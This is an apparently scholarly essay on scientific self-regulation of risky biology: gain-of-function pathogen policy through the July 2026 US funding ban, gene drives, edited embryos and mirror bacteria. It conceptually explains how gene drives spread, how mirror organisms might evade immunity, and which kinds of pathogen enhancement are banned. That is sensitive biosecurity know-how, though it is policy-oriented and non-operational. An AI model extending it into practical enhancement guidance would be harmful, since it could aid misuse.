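Manufacturers disputed for years the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists who had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s reported a severe seasonal loss, much larger than anyone had predicted, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to limit CFCs and later tightened the limits to a ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined the agreement. Limiting CFCs was easier because only a few companies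 made most of them and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Monitoring helped enforce the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China took action against illegal producers, and the emissions fell.

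## Enhanced pathogens, 2001–2026: from voluntary pause to funding ban

Air monitoring exposed the factories that broke the ban on CFCs, but no instrument can detect a risky experiment inside a virology laboratory, so outsiders usually learn about one from the scientists doing it. Twenty years ago the American government largely trusted those scientists to recognise a dangerous experiment and decide what to do about it. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for a class of experiments, and scientists who misreport their work can now lose federal grants for up to five years.

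The argument is about gain-of-function research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters say it shows which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic, so that health officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics say the research itself could cause a pandemic.

### The Fink report

In January 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much deadlier. That autumn somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, restricting access to anthrax could hardly have stopped him, because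 he was authorized to work with it.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, how to keep terrorists from exploiting biological research. The Fink report, published in 2004, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine useless. It proposed that these experiments be reviewed before they began, mostly by the local biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA research. Scientists and journals would still decide what to publish. In effect, the committee applied the Asilomar model to deliberate misuse, which Asilomar's organisers had kept off the agenda.

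The government set up the national advisory board that Fink's committee wanted, but for eight years required no review of the seven kinds of experiment. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this research, calls the committee's report "excellent yet neglected" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026).

### Bird flu and the voluntary pause

The neglect mattered in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The NIH had paid for both projects, and the advisory board saw them only when the papers were ready for publication.

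In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the key details. Ten days later Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious-disease institute, and two other NIH leaders defended the research in the Washington Post under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full. Nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them, so the board had to choose between publishing them and suppressing them.

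On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they had stopped to give the community time and resumed in January 2013, a month before the US government published new rules for such work. But the researchers said that colleagues who depended on US funding should wait for those rules.

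The pause showed real restraint, but less than the moratorium before Asilomar. Unlike Paul Berg's committee, the influenza researchers called a halt only after the most disputed experiments were finished. They used the year mainly for discussion and produced nothing like the tests on weakened *E. coli* that later helped scientists understand the hazards of recombinant DNA. They also decided for themselves when to start again.

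In a 2012 article, Fauci wrote that scientists might say, as he had, that the benefits of the work outweighed the risks, because a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature. He added that supporters of the work had a responsibility to answer people's concerns. Wain-Hobson criticizes the article in *The Fauci factor* (2026). He argues that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the controversy, and that the Washington Post article kept virologists quiet because its authors ran the NIH. He also points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, which the H5N1 work had not helped predict.

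That last point is weak, since nobody expected influenza research to predict a coronavirus. The complaint about the missing analysis is much stronger. Fauci may have been right about the balance of risks and benefits, but in 2011 he had no calculation to support his view, and his institute had funded the research.

### Lipsitch and Fouchier's quarrel over the risk

In October 2014, after that summer's lapses in handling anthrax, smallpox and influenza, the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus disease. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. The NIH soon exempted several projects because the pause had covered work needed to develop vaccines and drugs.

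Two months later Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated in the journal mBio how likely one laboratory was to start a pandemic in a year of work on a deadly influenza virus that spreads easily.

They began with American records from 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at safety level 3, or 0.2 percent a year. (One laboratory working for one year is a laboratory-year.) From models of how influenza spreads, they took the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak to be between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying gives

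0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent;

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 percent.

Ten laboratories working for ten years would therefore have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby also multiplied the yearly risk by the number of people a pandemic might kill, and got an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The average is high, even though almost every year would pass without a death, because a pandemic would kill so many people.

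Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015, calculating that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated a risk of starting a pandemic that was 3 million to 33 million times higher.

Part of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby averaged over American laboratories that handled many kinds of germ, while Fouchier wanted people to judge his laboratory by its own precautions. He also objected, correctly, that none of the infections in the American records involved a virus. But by the rule of three, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 3/2,044, or about 0.15 percent, which is not much lower than the 0.2 percent he was disputing. The real upper limit is higher, because many of those laboratories never worked with viruses.

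Most of the gap comes from multiplying together the risk reductions from separate safeguards. Fouchier's staff worked with sealed cabinets and protective equipment, and they had vaccines, antiviral drugs and a plan to isolate anyone exposed. Each of these lowers the risk, but lowering it by a factor of 3 million takes six or seven safeguards that each stop nine failures in ten and fail independently of one another.

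One mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. After a mix-up like the mislabelled influenza of 2014, nobody has a reason to use the sealed cabinet, give workers the drugs or isolate them. If such a mistake started an outbreak only once in a million laboratory-years, the total risk would be at least 33,000 times Fouchier's figure, however good his cabinets were.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also disagreed with Fouchier about how dangerous the virus would be to people. They assumed a virus that spreads well among people and kills at least 1 percent of those it infects. Fouchier thought his was probably less dangerous than that, but this will stay uncertain because nobody can ethically test it on people.

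Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is crude. It rests on only four infections, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent, and Fouchier is probably right that his laboratory was safer than average. But even if their estimate is ten or a hundred times too high, a government should still worry about the risk. Fouchier's estimate depends on knowing how often rare failures happen. Nobody knows this, because measuring it would take too long, as would testing an aircraft's software for a billion hours.

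### A panel with little to review

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the first Trump administration set up a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals. According to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, the panel only ever reviewed a handful of projects and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. (He wrote this for Reason, a libertarian magazine that is hostile to the research.)

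The panel reviewed few projects, but it saw only those that funding agencies such as the NIH sent it, so nobody could tell from that number how much risky research there was. Britschgi says the NIH paid for gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan even during the pause, and never sent it to the panel afterwards. NIH officials maintained that the work did not meet the government's definition. They may be right, but the NIH was deciding whether the rule covered work it had already chosen to fund.

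This arrangement can fail even when scientists and officials are honest. A virologist who has spent ten years on a method will see its benefits more clearly than its dangers, a bias that Berg and Pollack also recognised. The official who chose the project has a similar stake in it. Scientists also have an incentive to decide that the rule does not apply to their project, because referring it for review delays the work by months.

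COVID-19 made research on enhanced pathogens a political issue. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy that sent more projects to special review. It was still narrower than a version proposed the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024), of the New York Times, that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

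Under the 2024 policy, scientists were still the first to judge their own work. In January 2025, NIH instructed them to assess each project when they proposed it and throughout its life. Only projects that a researcher flagged went on to a committee at the institution, and funding agencies again decided which of those needed the tougher federal review.

### The 2025 order and the forty suspended projects

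The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and suspended such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

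They were soon proved right. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that the NIH gave researchers until the end of June to say whether their grants complied. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) reproduces the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which covered work that made any disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, whether or not the agent could cause a pandemic.

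In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses.

Almost no virology was on the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and one of the fiercest critics of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the NIH's virology officers "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their projects. He said dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. Ebright is a partisan, and nobody has published an independent check of his count. But even people who wanted strict controls thought the list was bad, and it is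 odd for a list aimed at pandemics to include tuberculosis but hardly any viruses.

So a blunt rule can stop a lot of harmless work and still miss dangerous work. The order took the decision away from scientists, but the NIH still needed people who knew the projects to identify which ones the order covered. Many of those people had chosen or carried out the research.

The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025 but came more than ten months late. Two advisers who wanted strict rules, Bryce Nickels and Edward Hammond, had lost their posts by then. Nickels told Britschgi that the arguments inside the NIH were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

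### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and officials released it eight days later. It bars federal money for research that aims at any of seven outcomes, achieves one or carries a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
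2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

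Wain-Hobson traces most of the list to the Fink report, and the list matches one in the government's March 2012 rules almost word for word. Those rules required agencies to review such experiments on 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins. The 2026 policy forbids funding such experiments on any biological agent.

Between banned and ordinary research, the policy puts "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes but which the scientists promise to keep from doing so. A project of this kind can get money after passing through several stages:

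1. The lead scientist attests in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy, and the institution certifies the answer.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five people at the institution assess the risks and benefits. They also write a plan to make sure that no banned research happens.
3. A single federal review body, whose members must be named and have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
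4. The funding agency decides, and the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year.

If a project unexpectedly turns into banned research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years for failing to recognise or report such work. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a wrong certification could also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

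The policy also tries to catch scientists who wrongly attest that it doesn't apply to them. Each year, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of all negative attestations. That is a large improvement on 2017, when the panel saw only what agencies chose to send. But the policy sets no minimum, and even at the full rate, a false attestation would have a three-in-four chance of escaping that year's audit. Every federally funded life-sciences proposal needs an attestation, so the full rate would probably require thousands of audits, and the review body may manage far fewer.

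Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) he called the policy a "paradigm shift". He is partly right, since one body for the whole government should be less attached to particular projects than the officials who chose them. But the agencies set up this body, officials can serve on it, and it can only make recommendations. Agency heads can also ask for a review within 30 days when work is critical to national security, which was one of the issues Nickels described.

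A fully independent regulator would need an act of Congress. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) explores the idea and gives scientists a self-interested reason to support it. A serious accident could turn the public against the life sciences, as the Three Mile Island accident increased opposition to new nuclear plants.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban applies only to federal funding, so a company that takes none can still do the experiments, subject to older laws such as the licensing rules for the most dangerous germs. The policy only encourages such companies to follow its procedures. Universities with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the ban does not cover it. The policy's first footnote says that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

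Purely computational work is also exempt, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes building the design in a laboratory. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. The exemption leaves a way around the rule, because one team can design an agent on a computer and someone without a federal grant can build it.

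Suppliers of custom DNA could close part of that route by checking what customers order. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require such checks. The 2025 executive order had also called for a new policy on synthetic DNA by early August of that year, and the White House missed that deadline too.

### Too permissive or too restrictive

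ASPR, the government's health-preparedness office, calls the policy a "single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Few of the scientists who commented found it clear. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). His criticism is more damaging than an opponent's would be, because he spent more than a decade asking for tighter control.

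Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who co-wrote the study of the 1977 influenza, was harsher. She thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. According to Huxiu, she also objected that researchers run experiments because they can't always predict the results. A scientist might therefore sign an honest attestation, get an unexpected result and face the penalties for not spotting it quickly enough.

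The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supported oversight in principle but said the policy's broad definitions and high penalties would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. It also called the line between banned and "potential" research ambiguous. This criticism has merit, because research is banned if a bad outcome is a "substantial risk" but reviewed if one "could potentially" happen. The policy defines "potential" as more than a trivial likelihood but doesn't define where a substantial risk begins. It also states that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", while a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of work that leads to medicines.

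Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. That would reduce accidents, but well-funded laboratories with trained staff were responsible for the lapses of 2014. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. A fair answer is that the 2017 panel could not review projects that had not been referred to it.

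These harms are hard to measure, because nobody can count the experiments that scientists decide not to propose. A young researcher choosing between two topics has good reason to avoid the one where a paperwork mistake could end a career. If enough of them do, the country loses expertise it would need in an epidemic. Supporters of the ban can reply that a single pandemic that began in a laboratory would do far more harm. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates support that argument for the experiments they cover, but they don't justify suspending research on tuberculosis.

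### Waiting for the guidance

Much now depends on how agencies interpret the policy, and even its deadlines are confusing. One passage gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their guidance. Another gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to send guidance to research institutions. The review body was due within 90 days, in October.

In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that the projects suspended in 2025 would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body existed. The agency has since paused at least several more. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the web page where it posts such rules, still described its requirements as forthcoming. By then the original 40 projects had been stopped for about 14 months, twice as long as the full moratorium before Asilomar.

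No agency appears to have met the shorter deadline. A newsletter on recent life-sciences rules by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the July policy but mentions no agency guidance. The newsletter could easily have missed a document issued that week, and agencies relying on the longer deadline have until January.

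## Gene drives, edited embryos and mirror life, 2012–2026

The influenza researchers paused only after their most disputed experiments, but biologists in three other fields tried to act earlier. Two of these fields, gene drives and embryo editing, depend on CRISPR, a tool introduced in 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen sequence. The third is mirror life, which nobody can make yet.

### Gene drives

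An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that reaches nearly all of them. The CRISPR version contains genes for a cutting enzyme and for a guide molecule that directs the cut, and it may also carry a gene for some other trait. It spreads in three steps:

1. A mosquito inherits the drive on one chromosome and a normal partner chromosome from its other parent.
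2. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the normal chromosome at the matching spot.
3. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome with the drive, so both chromosomes now carry it.

Suppose the copying always works, the drive does not harm its carriers and mating is random. An egg or sperm then lacks the drive only if the parent inherited it on neither chromosome, so the share of chromosomes without the drive is squared each generation. If 1 percent of chromosomes carry the drive initially, the share without it after n generations is 0.99^(2^n). That is 53 percent after six generations and less than 1 percent after nine. Mosquitoes can go through nine generations in under a year. An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would still be on around 1 percent of chromosomes.

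A drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, or wipe them out. But a few escaped insects could also alter a whole species.

Austin Burt, a biologist at Imperial College London, proposed using gene drives against pests in 2003, but they were very hard to build. Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised in 2013 that CRISPR would make them much easier to build. In July 2014 he and his colleagues described the idea in eLife, with a companion article on regulation in Science, before they had built a drive in any animal. Esvelt wanted outsiders to have a chance to object, whereas Szilárd had responded to a dangerous idea with secrecy. Esvelt also thought drives would make poor weapons, because they need many generations to spread, DNA sequencing can detect them, and a second drive can overwrite the first. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that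 he later questioned whether scientists were entitled to do research in which one mistake could have consequences everywhere.

Within months of the warning, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, had built the first such drive in an animal. They had arrived at a similar design independently, and by the end of 2014 they had it working in fruit flies. They kept the flies behind several physical barriers, but the drive had no built-in limit, so one escaped fly might have been enough to spread it. The leading groups agreed on safeguards in July 2015, about a year after the first warning, when Gantz, Bier, Burt, Esvelt and more than twenty other scientists jointly recommended ways to confine such experiments.

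One of these safeguards is the split drive, which Esvelt and his colleagues tested in yeast in 2015. They put the gene for the cutting enzyme elsewhere in the DNA, where nothing helps it spread. If an organism escapes, its descendants soon inherit the guide without the enzyme, and the drive stops working.

Esvelt's original proposal, in 2014, had included using drives against invasive species. By late 2017 he and his colleagues had calculated that even an inefficient drive would probably spread far beyond its release site, and he publicly called the suggestion a mistake. He preferred a *daisy-chain drive*, in which element C makes element B spread, and B spreads element A, which carries the desired trait. Nothing makes C spread, so it becomes rarer as its carriers mate with wild animals. B then stops spreading, followed by A. The designers warned that a chance rearrangement of the DNA could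 let one element copy itself, which would remove the limit.

A drive that dies out is less useful against malaria because the mosquitoes live across much of Africa, so the leading project, Target Malaria, wants a drive that keeps spreading. By the end of 2025 nobody had released one in the wild, partly because governments were now involved in the decision. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity rejected a ban but called for case-by-case risk assessments and consultation with local communities. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government halted Target Malaria's work there after the project released modified mosquitoes, although these did not contain a drive.

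### Edited embryos

In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR to edit human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The editing often failed, and it sometimes cut DNA in the wrong places. If an edited embryo became a child, the changes could pass to later generations.

That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar. The closing statement said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. It allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue, but the organisers had no way to enforce any of these terms.

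Less than three years later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used edited embryos to start pregnancies. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father had the virus. But clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the babies had little to gain. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and at least one of the twins seemed to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

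Several American scientists had known of He's plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard in February 2018 that He meant to go ahead, and told him not to. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy that April and objected by email, but stayed on the advisory board of one of He's companies. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, also knew. Stanford later cleared its researchers of wrongdoing. None of these scientists alerted the public. They had heard in confidence, some may have thought they had talked him out of it, and there was no obvious place to report him. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended creating a place to report such work.

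Baltimore called the births "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The scientists had foreseen the danger and agreed to abstain, but one person who wanted to be first was enough to break the agreement. He had found some encouragement in a 2017 report by the American academies, which said that editing embryos intended for pregnancy might be acceptable in future, for serious diseases and under strict supervision.

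He Jiankui later received a three-year prison sentence, and two colleagues got lighter ones. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, writes that He, now free, still expects people to see him as a pioneer. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced similar plans in 2019 but did not carry them out after his government called them premature. Law and the threat of prison may therefore have restrained scientists more than the summit statement did, but they came too late to protect the three children.

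The commercial pressure has grown since then. In 2025 several American start-ups said they wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million, with backers reported to include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It promised to do only research until it could show the method was safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials, but the ban must be renewed every year, and a company could move abroad. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

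### How a mirror bacterium could spread

Many of life's molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because all these molecules would have to flip at once, so the hazard will exist only if somebody builds it.

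A mirror bacterium's parts would fit together normally, but they would not fit the molecules of other living things. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could defeat an immune system at several stages. The receptors that detect bacteria mostly depend on the handedness of molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and often fail to provoke antibodies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibody production.

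Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might kill simply by multiplying. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Scientist that everyone would in effect have a severe immune deficiency against this one form of life (*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*).

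Outdoors, the viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and amoebae might swallow them but fail to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, because they could not use most chiral nutrients. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow well without any chiral nutrients.

Mirror bacteria could be dangerous even if they grew slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural bacteria double every hour and predators kill half of them every hour, so the population stays level. If mirror bacteria doubled only every 10 hours but lost half their number every 20 hours, their population would still double every 20 hours. One cell would have about 70 billion descendants after 30 days if food lasted. If they lost half their number every 8 hours, they would die out. The danger therefore depends heavily on how fast mirror bacteria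 would die in soil, water and living bodies, which nobody has measured.

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would do badly. He told Zadeh that they would face fierce competition from natural organisms and could not eat the same food, and that people who want a moratorium have not taken these obstacles seriously enough. Adamala and colleagues do discuss the food problem and admit that their analysis is uncertain. They say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

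Another doubt concerns glycans, the carbohydrates on the surface of cells. Natural glycans already come in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both, so it might notice a mirror bacterium. Scientists can test part of this with mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, said in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) that such experiments should come next. His centre's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium, but he considers the evidence on immunity less certain.

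### From grant proposal to warning

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people took notice, because making an organism seemed very far off.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that nobody there was an immunologist or an expert on infectious disease. The foundation then awarded grants to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Ireland and Zadeh put the total at about $4 million, but Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives $3 million. China and Germany also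 funded work on mirror biology.

The same year, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research into catastrophic risks, began paying Esvelt, by then at MIT, to study threats including mirror life. In February 2022 he told Relman about his fears over dinner, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, and none of them could. From late 2023 a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who held one of the 2019 grants. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first.

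On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in Science, along with a 299-page technical report. They said mirror life was probably at least a decade away and that nobody should create it unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. They also wanted to stop people making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but proposed no new limits on ordinary research with mirror molecules.

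They considered weaker safeguards but rejected them, which left not making mirror bacteria as the only option. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, much as Curtiss did with χ1776. But evolution or a mistake could undo this dependence, and someone who had the first cell could remove it fairly easily. Containment also fails too often for an organism that must never escape.

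Some critics distrust the warning because of its funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder has ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to threats to humanity's future, and also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning. This funding is a reason to check the argument carefully, but several signatories were giving up their own goals. Adamala had a grant to pursue mirror cells, and Glass realised with horror where twenty years of his work on synthetic cells might lead. Their warning is more persuasive than one from people with nothing to lose, although both could go on studying synthetic cells made of molecules with natural handedness.

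In February 2025, at a meeting for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, scientists drew up a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed it. The statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build such an organism, as the Drell panel had wanted for nuclear weapons. Two of the Science authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

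This is the optimists' strongest recent example. Scientists who had been paid to pursue a goal looked for its dangers, changed their minds in public and stopped at least a decade before anyone could have been hurt, which left more time than any earlier group in this history had allowed.

### Where to draw the line

Conferences followed in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September, and the US National Academies held a workshop later that month. Almost everybody agreed that mirror life would be a bad idea, but not on which earlier steps to restrict.

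The leading critic, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, argued in a Nature comment that broad limits would be premature (Zhu 2025). His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and it is still years from success. A whole mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled, and nobody can yet build even a natural cell from separate parts.

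Zhu also stressed the benefits of mirror molecules. Enzymes break them down slowly and the immune system mostly ignores them, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome could speed up the search for such drugs. He compared early restrictions to banning genetic engineering before it had produced human insulin.

That comparison supports his argument less than he thinks. Biologists did pause some of that work in 1974, and Genentech still made human insulin four years later. But he is right that a ban on the wrong step could do harm, and the warning also supports continuing research on mirror molecules, as he does.

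Others were blunter. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, Gigi Gronvall said research bans put "the cart before the horse", and the founder of a company developing mirror drugs called most of the concerns overblown. Zhu declares competing interests too. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist, thinks mirror life distracts from existing biological threats. *Mirror Life* (Turner, 2025) reports his argument that scientists have repeatedly predicted disasters, from recombinant DNA onwards, that never arrived. This is the clean-record argument again, and past safety is little guide to the risk from an organism that would be immune to most of what limits other bacteria.

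The dispute is therefore largely about the mirror ribosome. Adamala sees it as the natural place to stop, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years would no longer apply once somebody had made a mirror ribosome. Zhu sees a huge gap between a ribosome and a living cell.

He would rather wait for a checkpoint, when scientists first assemble separate parts into a natural cell that can reproduce itself. He expects there would still be time to make rules after that, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) also proposed stopping to reassess the research at set stages, in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the warning in Science. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*,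 a reply also published in Issues in Science and Technology, called this an excellent method for legitimate researchers but said it paid too little attention to people who might want to cause a catastrophe.

### Governments and the Singapore conference

By 2026 UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on work towards mirror organisms, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other charities had said they would not fund it. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high, and in July the United States barred federal funding for such work. But there is no binding global ban, and many of these restrictions do not cover private money.

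RAND, an American research organisation, published two papers on 31 July. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that governments had not yet set out policy responses, although the American funding ban had come out three days earlier. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argued against waiting and adjusting the rules as science advances, on the grounds that there are few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. It recommended that the United States work closely with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

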